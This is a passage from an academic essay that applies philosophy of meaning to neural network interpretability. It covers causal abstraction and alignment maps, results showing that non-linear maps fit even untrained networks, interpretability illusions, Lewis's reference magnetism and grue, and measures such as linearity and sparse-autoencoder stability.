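Networks rarely keep a variable like B₁ in a single entry of their activations. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites each activation in new coordinates. They replace one or more of these coordinates with those of a source activation and then undo the map. The simplest useful maps are linear ones that rotate activation space. With the earlier direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation (2, 1, 0), a rotation that makes the direction the first coordinate axis turns the activation into (2, −1, 0). If the source activation has a 5 in that coordinate, the swap gives (5, −1, 0), and undoing the rotation gives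 (3.8, 3.4, 0). Steering by three times the direction produced the same activation. A claim that one feature direction represents a variable is therefore a claim about a linear alignment map that gives the variable a single coordinate.

Researchers find the map with a method called distributed alignment search. They keep the network's weights fixed and train the map so that swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

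Even an IIA of 100% doesn't determine every label. Suppose we swap the labels for the first pair, so that the state for a matching pair counts as "different", and do the same for the second pair. The same final rule still gives the right answers, because it checks only whether the two values are equal, and flipping both doesn't change that.

### An alignment for every algorithm

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any invertible function as a map, the definition excludes almost nothing. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

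- One could list all possible inputs one after another. This is true of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, and for every possible output, some activation makes the remaining layers produce that output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order from input to output, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
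- The network solves the task.

So for any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives an IIA of 100%. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the assumption about different inputs with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in models with very large vocabularies, but this seems rare.

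To see why the theorem holds, take an algorithm whose only internal variable is B₁. No layer loses information, so an activation identifies the whole input and therefore the value of B₁. The proof uses a map that scrambles activations so that each new coordinate alone identifies the original activation. Suppose the map turns the base activation into (0.31, 0.74) and the source activation into (0.58, 0.22), with the first coordinate representing B₁ and the second unused. We can then read B₁ from the first coordinate with a look-up table, where 0.31 means "match" and 0.58 means "no match".

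The swap produces (0.58, 0.74). No ordinary input leads to this combination, so we can choose which activation it becomes when we undo the map. The 0.58 gives the new value of B₁ and the 0.74 identifies the base input, which together determine the algorithm's answer, say "no". By assumption, some activations make the remaining layers answer "no", and we choose one that isn't already in use. An unused one always exists, because the possible combinations can be listed one by one, while the activations that lead to "no" form a continuum. For algorithms with more variables, the proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry information forward.

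The match here comes from the map, which contains the algorithm's answer for every possible swap and translates each answer into an activation that will produce it. The network contributes little more than distinct activations for distinct inputs and a way of producing each output. If a perfect match were enough for content, any variable that occurs in some algorithm for a task would be represented in every sufficiently large network that solves the task.

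### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. They started with a network that had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the matching task almost perfectly. Each object in the task was made of four numbers. With linear maps, two algorithms that compare pairs fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. An earlier study had found the same pattern, which seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. But with non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer.

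The researchers then repeated the test on an untrained network with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80%. As training progressed, simpler maps began to do well too.

The other experiments tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. In the largest, with 410 million parameters, a sufficiently complex map gave an almost perfect match at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear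 maps improved roughly as the model did and came close to a perfect match only at the end.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but they fall short of it for a matching-task algorithm that simply stores the first object. No map trained on the full data made that algorithm fit much better than chance, though a map trained on only 1,000 examples could reach over 99% on those same examples. The theorem's map presumably exists, but the trained maps were too simple to capture it.

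Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Their maps did work on new sentences when the names were familiar. When they trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still matched perfectly and a linear map matched fairly well. This is the study's best evidence that the trained model has something the untrained one lacks, and it comes from testing on new names rather than from the IIA score on familiar ones.

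Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify using only linear maps, though they find the idea appealing. Some of their linear maps also scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

### Rivals that need no strange maps

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods have different intermediate steps, so a neuron that represents "A or B" under one method may represent something else under the other.

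The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each of their neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the activations. The researchers also looked for groups of neurons that matched the variables of two candidate algorithms under interchange interventions, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These matches only assigned ranges of activation to 0 or 1, so they didn't depend on anything like the scrambling in Sutter and colleagues' proof.

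When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, but nobody has shown that the effect continues at that scale.

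Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so the same circuit must have several interpretations. A coarse description and a detailed one can both be right. Méloux and colleagues tried to count only rivals at the same level, and they ignored interpretations that only swap 0 and 1, to avoid trivial over-counting. This is reasonable when the aim is to find an algorithm, but a theory of content can't ignore the swap, because it exchanges *true* and *false*.

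Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar problems in pretrained language models. In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also carried over to new questions. Yavuz then replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions. This changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital, even though the zeroing results alone would fit that interpretation.

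In another experiment, models had to get from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character made three models answer "Simba" instead of "Scar", and the method worked on most similar questions. The activations did vary with the question, but copying them from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect was disruption. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two smaller groups with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. This evidence supports the claim that some neurons matter, but it is weaker support for the claim that these neurons, and no others, represent Simba.

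### An effect through an idle pathway

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described another way an intervention can mislead, even with a linear map. It can happen in a very small network that takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The second entry is always 0 and the output ignores the first, so the output is always x and comes entirely from the third entry.

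The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) doesn't involve the third entry. An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3). If we replace the first activation's component along this direction with the second's, we get (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if we had changed the input to 3. Ablation is equally misleading. Removing the direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0. The same ablation gives 0 for every input, so the direction looks both sufficient and necessary.

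The first entry carries information that the network never uses, and the second could affect the output but normally never changes. The intervention succeeds by moving the information from the first to the second, which opens a pathway that is idle when the network runs by itself. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu's group also argued that an explanation found in this way can still help predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute settled once each side says what it wants an explanation for. Sutter and colleagues treat the illusion as one of several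 known difficulties for causal abstraction, along with the existence of rival explanations.

This settlement suits someone who only wants to control a model, but it is less satisfactory for a theory of content. The direction in the small network carries information about x, and changing the direction changes the output, but the network doesn't use that information. The direction therefore fails Harding's condition of use. To be consistent with that condition, the behavioural criterion has to prioritise effects that travel along pathways the model uses when no one is intervening on it.

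### Can causal structure still support content?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. Any alignment map, however strange, gives a researcher a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms, at least in principle. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every such claim is a good explanation of what the network does.

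On their account, an internal variable can get its content from its place in a causal structure if the inputs and outputs already have contents. Suppose the second pair in the matching task is two faces. B₂ then meets Harding's conditions for representing that the faces have the same expression, because it carries that information, the algorithm uses it to answer, and it can be wrong. If both faces are smiling and we force B₂ to 0, the algorithm gives a wrong answer because B₂ misrepresents the faces. The part of a network that corresponds to B₂ can inherit this content.

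Error is harder to explain when nobody has intervened on the network. Suppose a network matches the algorithm except on one odd pair of faces. Their expressions differ, but they put the network in the state it normally enters when expressions are the same, so it gives the wrong answer. We could say that it misrepresented the faces, but an algorithm whose variable means *same expression, or this odd pair* fits the network perfectly, and on that interpretation it made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and also Kripke's, with the new variable corresponding to quus and sameness to plus. If we always choose the best-fitting algorithm, a network can't make mistakes on its own. Geiger and colleagues conclude that explaining misrepresentation seems to require preferring some algorithms that fit slightly less well.

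They suggest several reasons for such a preference. The less exact algorithm may be simpler, and simple algorithms may predict more. A larger system may also treat the network's wrong answers as errors and correct them, moving the network towards the simpler algorithm. They develop the point about prediction most. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and our explanation is that she compares each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect her to succeed with up and down arrows too, once she can tell them apart. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness only within some narrower range of objects.

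Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit for which causal structure alone seems to lead to the wrong conclusion. The circuit computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, which it gets directly from all four objects. No part of it is devoted to the second pair. However, D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so we can translate B₂ as whether they are equal. To set B₂ to "match", we rewire D₂ to copy D₁. The circuit implements the original algorithm on their definition, but they doubt that we should explain its success by saying that it represents whether the second pair matches.

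Their answer to the theorem relies partly on strange maps being hard to find. They report that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn such maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. This is true only for the algorithm that stores the first object. The same kind of network learned nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms, even on language models that couldn't do the task, so difficulty of learning doesn't reliably rule out strange maps. Requiring a match to extend to new cases worked better, since it separated the trained Pythia model from the untrained one.

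### What has to be added to the effects

A usable behavioural criterion must limit which alignment maps are allowed, because otherwise the theorem applies. The usual choice is to allow only linear maps, which already treats some ways of dividing up activation space as more natural than others. The criterion must also require that interventions stay close to the activations and pathways the model uses by itself, and that contents predict what happens on inputs unlike those used to find them. With these additions, we could dismiss the perfect scores from untrained models and the direction that works through an idle pathway.

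We still couldn't choose between *true* and *false* in the two-value example, because the swapped interpretation makes the same predictions for every input and intervention. We also couldn't exclude a version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers larger than anyone will ever test. More experiments of the same kind won't help in either case, so to reject these interpretations we need a reason to prefer one content over another that fits the effects equally well.

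## Why should natural categories be preferred?

Lewis looked for this reason in the contents themselves. He thought some categories are better candidates than others for anyone to think or talk about, because they mark real similarities between things. One of his examples of a poor candidate was grue, an invented colour.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced grue in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) as a puzzle about induction. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for an emerald first dug up in 2101.

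The same puzzle arises for the meaning of a feature direction. A direction that has responded to green things in every test so far has also responded to grue things in every test, and its effects so far are consistent with either meaning.

Goodman defined a companion colour, bleen, to answer the objection that grue is suspicious because its definition mentions a date. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is green and nobody does. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would find green the odd colour, because they would have to mention a date to define it. For them, a thing would be green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is bleen and nobody does. The two definitions have the same form, so we can't call green simpler until we have chosen a language.

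### Natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous. A particular sparrow, a left shoe and the Eiffel Tower form a class, so they share a property that nothing else has. Any two things, even perfect duplicates, therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing a property in this sense is no evidence of resemblance.

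Lewis therefore picks out a small minority of natural properties. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue things. Even grue things rank above most classes, which are miscellaneous. The fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, are the most natural. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the fundamental ones. The chains for cats and pencils are long, but a random class would need a far longer one.

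### Lewis's reply to Putnam

Putnam's permutation argument showed that we can shuffle what words refer to without changing which sentences are true. Lewis took this to refute the view that an interpretation is correct if it makes our total theory true, because almost any world contains enough things to make almost any consistent theory true under some interpretation. He concluded that something else must rule interpretations out and, adapting a suggestion by the philosopher Gary Merrill, proposed that it was the naturalness of what the words refer to. This rules out the shuffled interpretations because they assign gerrymandered classes to ordinary words.

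Putnam's answer about "causes" applies to "natural" too, since we can reinterpret that word along with the rest. Lewis replied that a correct interpretation has to satisfy the naturalness constraint, not just make a sentence about it true. In the same way, reinterpreting the word "strong" doesn't make a bridge strong enough for its traffic.

On Lewis's view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between naturalness and fit with what people say and think. Naturalness can be outweighed, as with the word "grue", which refers to an unnatural property because philosophers use it in a way that no more natural property fits. Lewis thought it was vague how the two should be weighed, so he expected some indeterminacy to remain.

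Lewis thought the same problem arose for thought, which he took to be prior to language. His argument treats an interpretation of a person as two sets of numbers, one for how probable she finds each way the world might be and another for how much she would like it. We can illustrate it with an example adapted from Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*. A diner orders mushroom soup. On the sensible interpretation, she gives a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10 to a world where her soup stays soup, and a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0 to a world where it turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. The expected value of ordering is

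0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

If we swap both numbers between the two worlds, she expects and wants the kangaroo, but the expected value is still 9. The two worlds would always look the same to her, so neither her evidence nor her behaviour favours either interpretation. A mistake about what she believes cancels a mistake about what she wants. Similarly, in the two-value network, a mistake about what the variable means cancels a mistake about the rule the later layers follow.

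Lewis concluded that we also need principles of charity, which must include a presumption in favour of natural contents. This was his solution to Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. Quus is less natural because its definition needs an extra clause for large numbers. Someone whose states fit both functions therefore means plus by default. They would mean quus only if they did something that fits plus badly, such as deciding to adopt quus.

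This view is now known as reference magnetism, because natural properties supposedly attract our words as a magnet attracts iron. Lewis used the name in a 2001 letter, according to *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (2019), but it appears in neither of his papers. *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams, 2010) gives an example that makes the view appealing. People once believed that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on how an observer is moving. With enough ingenuity, we could interpret their word "simultaneous" as referring to some complicated relation that makes most of what they said true. We prefer to say that they were talking about simultaneity and were wrong about it.

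### The balance as a score

Lewis never turned the balance into a formula, but we can write a simple version as

score = fit − w × complexity,

where the weight w is the amount of fit that we would give up to avoid one unit of complexity. As a toy measure of complexity, Williams suggests counting the connectives ("and", "or" and "not") in a property's shortest definition.

Suppose we run 1,000 tests on a direction and measure fit as the percentage of results that a content predicts. *Green* predicts 950 results, and so does *grue*, since all the tests take place before 2100. The other 50 tests involve turquoise things in dim light, which the network treats as green. *Green, or turquoise in dim light* predicts all 1,000. If "green", "blue" and "turquoise" are basic words, *green* has no connectives, *grue* has four and the third content has two. The last two columns take "grue" and "bleen"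 as basic instead of "green" and "blue".

| Content | Fit | Connectives | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 4 | Connectives from grue and bleen | Score if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *green* | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 4 | 79 |
| *grue* | 95 | 4 | 91 | 79 | 0 | 95 |
| *green, or turquoise in dim light* | 100 | 2 | 98 | 92 | 6 | 76 |

In the ordinary language, *green* beats *grue* at any weight w above zero. But the third content wins when w is 1, so the network made no mistakes about the turquoise things, whereas *green* wins when w is 4, so the network made 50. The result changes at w = 2.5, and no further test of the network would show whether the right weight is above or below that.

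The weight can't be too high either. Suppose that *grue* fits 90% of what philosophers say with the word "grue" and *green* fits only 50%. *Grue* then wins only if w is below 10. A weight between 2.5 and 10 gives sensible answers in both cases, but we found this range by first deciding which answers were sensible.

The choice of language matters even more. If we start from "grue" and "bleen", the same evidence and weight favour *grue*. Lewis would reply that the only language that counts is the one whose basic predicates stand for the fundamental properties of physics. "Green" isn't basic in that language, but "grue" would presumably have a longer definition, because it has to include the definitions of both "green" and "blue".

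However, nobody can write these definitions. Azzouni (2017), in *Reference Magnetism*, quotes Williams's later admission that he has no idea how one would define shoes or string in terms of microphysics. Azzouni adds that attempts to measure the complexity of a formula have all failed, and that such measures have little to do with what scientists mean when they call a theory simple. The difficulty is at least as great for the contents that interpretability researchers care about, such as *sycophancy* and *refusal*. We don't know how far either is from physics, or which is further.

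### Did Lewis need naturalness at all?

Schwarz argues that naturalness has only a small role in Lewis's theory of meaning, and that Lewis could have dropped it. In Lewis's main account of language, conventions determine the conditions under which speakers may use a sentence. "It's raining" is about the weather because people try to use it only when it is raining and expect others to do the same. Naturalness is then needed mainly for sentences too long for anyone to use. For thought, what people perceive and do rules out most strange interpretations, and other principles of charity rule out many of the rest. For example, charity counts against interpreting someone as wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake, whereas naturalness does not, because mud is no less natural than soup.

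Schwarz also objects that magnetism would allow words to have secret meanings. Suppose someone defines "poiu" as applying to the number 7 and to every member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration alone form a far more natural class, so "poiu" might come to mean only them without anyone noticing.

Schwarz went further and claimed that Lewis didn't believe what he wrote in *Putnam's Paradox*. Lewis's letters are strong evidence against this. *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* quotes several, including one from 1988 in which he calls his own view "inegalitarian-descriptivist". The article also explains why he might have wanted magnetism. His theory of conventions dealt with whole sentences, and he had doubted since the 1970s that such conventions determine what individual words refer to. But Schwarz could still be right that Lewis didn't need to believe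 in magnetism, since the letters are only evidence that he did.

Schwarz's alternative is harder to apply to feature directions. No community uses a direction to communicate, so no convention determines when to use it, and a direction is more like a word than a sentence. But Lewis's theory of thought gives contents to a person's state as a whole, so applying it to a single direction already goes beyond what he argued for.

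### Can naturalness overrule the speaker?

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, asks whether naturalness could ever overrule speakers who know all the relevant facts. Speakers who learn the chemistry judge that "gold" refers to the element and not to anything that is either gold or fool's gold, so their judgment can explain the reference without magnetism. Naturalness also seems to matter more for "mass" than for "weight", and hardly at all for "Canberra", which matches speakers' own views of how natural these things are. If naturalness could overrule informed speakers, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends.

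Chalmers therefore prefers a weak form of magnetism, on which naturalness matters because speakers themselves mean to pick out a natural kind. The strong form could still be used to break ties that speakers' judgements leave open, though Chalmers finds even this suspicious. On the weak view, we can't assume that a direction has a natural content without evidence that the network itself treats the category as a natural kind. For example, the gold direction might stop activating on descriptions of shiny yellow rocks after the network reads that fool's gold is a different mineral.

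### Why would naturalness attract anything?

The most common complaint about magnetism is that nobody has explained why it should be true. Williams points out that the ancient Romans knew nothing about charge or quarks, and it would be strange if the meanings of their words depended on how the things they talked about were related to such properties. Why logical notions like "and" should be magnetic is even harder to see, since they aren't physical properties. One reply is that we should judge a theory of meaning by whether it correctly predicts what words refer to. If magnetism does this better than its rivals, we have discovered that natural properties are magnetic.

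Lewis had a different reply. He thought that for something to have a content is just for the best interpretation to assign it that content, and that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation best. On this view it is no accident that we favour natural properties, just as it is no accident on his theory of laws that the laws of nature are simple. He thought the problem of interpretation couldn't be solved if every property were an equally good candidate. But this supports having some constraint, not naturalness in particular.

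Williams shows how hard it is to defend this choice. He imagines two theorists who differ only in the language they use to measure complexity. Sensible Sandy uses Lewis's preferred language, while Crazy Cate uses one in which every basic predicate stands for the shuffled counterpart of a natural property. In the example of Ann and Bob, one of Cate's basic predicates might apply to anyone whose counterpart is tall. The shuffled interpretations that Sandy finds complicated are simple by Cate's measure, and they make the same sentences true as the unshuffled ones. So the problem of grue and bleen returns when we choose the language for measuring complexity. Williams draws on Hartry Field's work to argue that which properties are magnetic may ultimately be a matter of convention, although Lewis could still say that one convention is objectively the best. Williams also defends theories that trade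 fit against simplicity without appealing to naturalness.

Even if Lewis is right about which predicates are natural, this may not be enough to make meanings determinate. Sud argues in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* that some meanings for logical words, such as "something", must also be more natural than others. Otherwise, on fairly weak assumptions, the meanings of logical words remain radically indeterminate, and on slightly stronger assumptions, so do those of ordinary predicates.

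### Biosemantics as a rival

Millikan's theory, biosemantics, relies on a history of selection rather than on naturalness, so the question of why naturalness should matter does not arise. *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories* (Kawczyński 2026) compares biosemantics with the appeal to naturalness as ways of choosing between rival theories of meaning. Kawczyński thinks both remove indeterminacy, but prefers biosemantics because evolution is a well-tested science, whereas there is no empirical theory of naturalness.

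Biosemantics has an indeterminacy problem of its own. Suppose an animal's ancestors survived by running away from creatures with hearts, and all of those creatures also had kidneys. Natural selection would have favoured running from creatures with hearts exactly as much as running from creatures with kidneys. Kawczyński replies that the facts about evolution are determinate even when our theory of it can't identify a function, and that small differences in selection eventually break such ties. This isn't convincing if the two features always occurred together, because then there was no difference for selection to act on.

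Critics have also doubted whether biosemantics applies to computers, which natural selection didn't produce. We can use training in place of selection, but the same problem arises. If developers trained a model to refuse exactly the requests that were harmful, we couldn't tell from its training history whether a direction represents *harmful* or *of the kind I was trained to refuse*. Someone who accepts Millikan's theory might still be able to use naturalness to decide between these meanings.

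### Natural for whom?

We have to decide what "natural" means before we can use naturalness to choose between those two contents. A category could be natural in the world, because its members resemble one another whether or not anyone notices. It could be natural for people, because they find it easy to learn and name. Or it could be natural for the model, because the network's structure and training make it easy to represent and use.

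A category can be natural for people without being natural for a model or in the world. A person watching a game of Othello would naturally sort the stones into black and white, but the small GPT model represented them more clearly as "mine" and "yours". The letters "coff" are an odd category for a person, who thinks of coffee, but perhaps not for a network that processes text as fragments of words. If a direction could mean either *harmful* or *of the kind I was trained to refuse*, the first is more natural for people, but the second might be more natural for the model. Both are so far from physics that it is hard to say which is more natural in the world.

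Lewis's argument supports only naturalness in the world. He denied that properties become natural because people take an interest in them. In his 2001 letter, he argued that we can single out some properties as special only if our thoughts already have fairly determinate contents, which is what naturalness was supposed to explain. Schwarz thinks Lewis was too quick to dismiss naturalness for human beings as circular.

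This circle doesn't arise when we interpret a language model, because our own thoughts have contents whatever the model's states represent. But then it is unclear why the model's contents should depend on what people find easy. One answer is that the model picked up our categories from the human-written text it learned from. If so, the categories that are natural for us are a useful guide because they are often natural for the model too.

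Naturalness for the model also avoids the circle, provided that we can define it by the network's structure without mentioning what any part represents. However, it depends on the thinker, whereas Lewis placed his constraint in the content. Only a weaker claim carries over from his argument, namely that fit leaves too many possible contents, so something else has to determine which is correct.

A preference for natural contents can help rule out *grue* and *quus*, but it does little to separate *true* from *false* in the two-value network. We can define either as "not" the other, so their definitions in Lewis's preferred language probably differ by at most one connective. For the model, the two may be equally natural, because a single direction can represent one at its positive end and the other at its negative end.

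## How could naturalness be measured inside a model?

Nobody can apply Lewis's ranking of properties to a language model, because nobody can define *harmful* or *sycophancy* in terms of physics. Researchers have instead proposed quantities computed from a network's activations. Most are meant to measure naturalness for the model, and a few naturalness in the world.

The naturalness criterion compares contents, such as *green* and *grue*, but most of these measures score directions. A high score may show that the network treats a direction as a unit, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. We can partly solve this problem by computing a difference-of-means direction for each candidate content and comparing their naturalness scores.

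### Linearity

A concept has a simple encoding if changing it always moves the activation in the same direction. The usual restriction to linear alignment maps, which blocks Sutter and colleagues' theorem, relies on this idea. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, treat linearity as a matter of degree. They measure a concept's direction separately in two contexts and take the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

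We can try this on grue. Suppose a network reads descriptions of gems, each green or blue, some examined before 2100 and some not. We average the activations for each of the four kinds. Subtracting blue from green gives (3, 1) for the gems examined before 2100 and (3, −1) for the others. Both lists have length √10, so the linearity of *green* is

(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8.

Among the gems examined before 2100, the grue ones are green and the bleen ones are blue, so subtracting bleen from grue gives (3, 1) again. Among the others, the grue ones are blue and the bleen ones are green, so the difference is (−3, 1) and the linearity of *grue* is −0.8. This network encodes *green* much more simply. We would get the same numbers if we had grown up speaking of grue and bleen, because we are comparing activations rather than definitions. We still had to choose the contexts, and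 a different choice could change the scores.

What determines the score? Yang and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simple case, a two-layer network without nonlinear steps that learns about two binary concepts. They also assumed that the data are symmetrical and that the output layer is always at its best setting. Let ν be the squared length of the part of the concept's direction that changes with context, divided by the squared length of the part that stays the same. In the example, these parts are (0, ±1) and (3, 0), so ν is 1/9, and the linearity is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν) = 0.8. At the end of training,

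ν = √(ν of the inputs × ν of the targets),

where the targets are the outputs that training rewards. If the inputs have a ν of 1, which means no linearity at all, and the targets have a ν of 1/81, the network ends with a ν of 1/9. If the targets specify each concept separately, their ν is 0 and the network's linearity becomes perfect.

A network trained to answer "grue" or "bleen" could therefore encode *grue* more simply than *green*. So linearity measures what is natural for a model given its training, and only indirectly what is natural in the world.

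Perfect linearity is also rare in practice. When Yang and colleagues trained a deeper network on images of coloured shapes, linearity rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. Linearity also depends on where in a layer it is measured. Yang and colleagues proved that two common nonlinear steps lower it, and found the same pattern in the language model Gemma 4 and the vision model DINOv3. Under mild assumptions, when a probe trained in one context is used in another, its error rate depends on the linearity multiplied by how well separated the two classes are in the new context. If the classes are well separated, the error might be 2% at a linearity of 1 and 16% at 0.5.

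### Sparsity

SAEs rely on another idea of simplicity, that the natural description of an activation uses few dictionary entries. This is plausible for language, since most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences. But sparsity can favour a less natural dictionary. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with an entry for each colour and each shape has six entries, two of which are active for any coloured shape. A dictionary with an entry for each combination, such as *red square*, has nine entries, only one of which is active for any coloured shape. The second is sparser, but it leaves out the fact that red squares and red circles share a colour.

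A single dictionary can also describe one activation in several equally sparse ways. Take the entries d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₃ = (0, 1, 0), and the activation (1.6, 0.8, 0). Then

(1.6, 0.8, 0) = d₁ + d₂ = 1.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₃.

Both descriptions are exact and use two entries. If d₂ is labelled "apology" and d₃ "punctuation", the activation involves an apology under one description and only punctuation under the other. The SAE's first layer returns only one of these descriptions, but someone could train a different first layer for the same dictionary. A penalty on total strength favours the first description, which has a total of 2.0, compared with 2.4 for the second. However, researchers often use that penalty only because it is easier to train with than a count of active entries.

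A more principled reply is to measure descriptions in bits. Recording a value that occurs with probability q takes −log₂ q bits. If d₁ has a strength of 1 in a quarter of its activations and a strength of 1.6 in one out of 32, the first value takes 2 bits and the second takes 5. If the rest of each description takes the same number of bits, the first description is shorter. This lets us choose between otherwise tied descriptions that use the same dictionary. When we compare dictionaries, we also have to decide how to count the bits needed for the dictionary itself, and the answer may depend on the code we use, just as the simplicity of *green* depended on the language.

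### Finding the same features twice

If a dictionary's entries were the model's natural units, we would expect to find them again when we retrain the dictionary. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only about 30% of their features between runs. They concluded that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

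But every entry could be genuine even if overlap is low. If a model had a million features and each SAE picked 131,000 of them at random, two SAEs would share only about 13% of their features. On that reading, the dictionaries differ because each is incomplete, and the features that recur may just be the most common ones.

Changing the size of the dictionary creates a more serious problem. Patrick Leask and colleagues, also in 2025, looked for canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. When they moved entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved its reconstructions, so the smaller one had missed something. They also trained a second SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that many were combinations. The direction for Einstein, for example, broke down into *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*.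 Some entries in the larger dictionary are therefore combinations, like the *red squares* in the earlier example, so it isn't simply a more complete version of the smaller one.

Stability measures naturalness in a model only relative to the method used. A dictionary entry that reappears in every SAE training run could reflect the model, the text, or a general tendency of SAEs. We can tell these apart only by changing the model as well.

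### Readable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To make the randomised models, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. They also used the models as they were before training began. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise for each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

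A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, the researchers showed a language model passages with some tokens marked and asked whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the chance that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as models grew.

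Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of the tokens on which each feature was most active. A feature that responds only to "coffee" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random models, because their features mostly responded to one token or a few.

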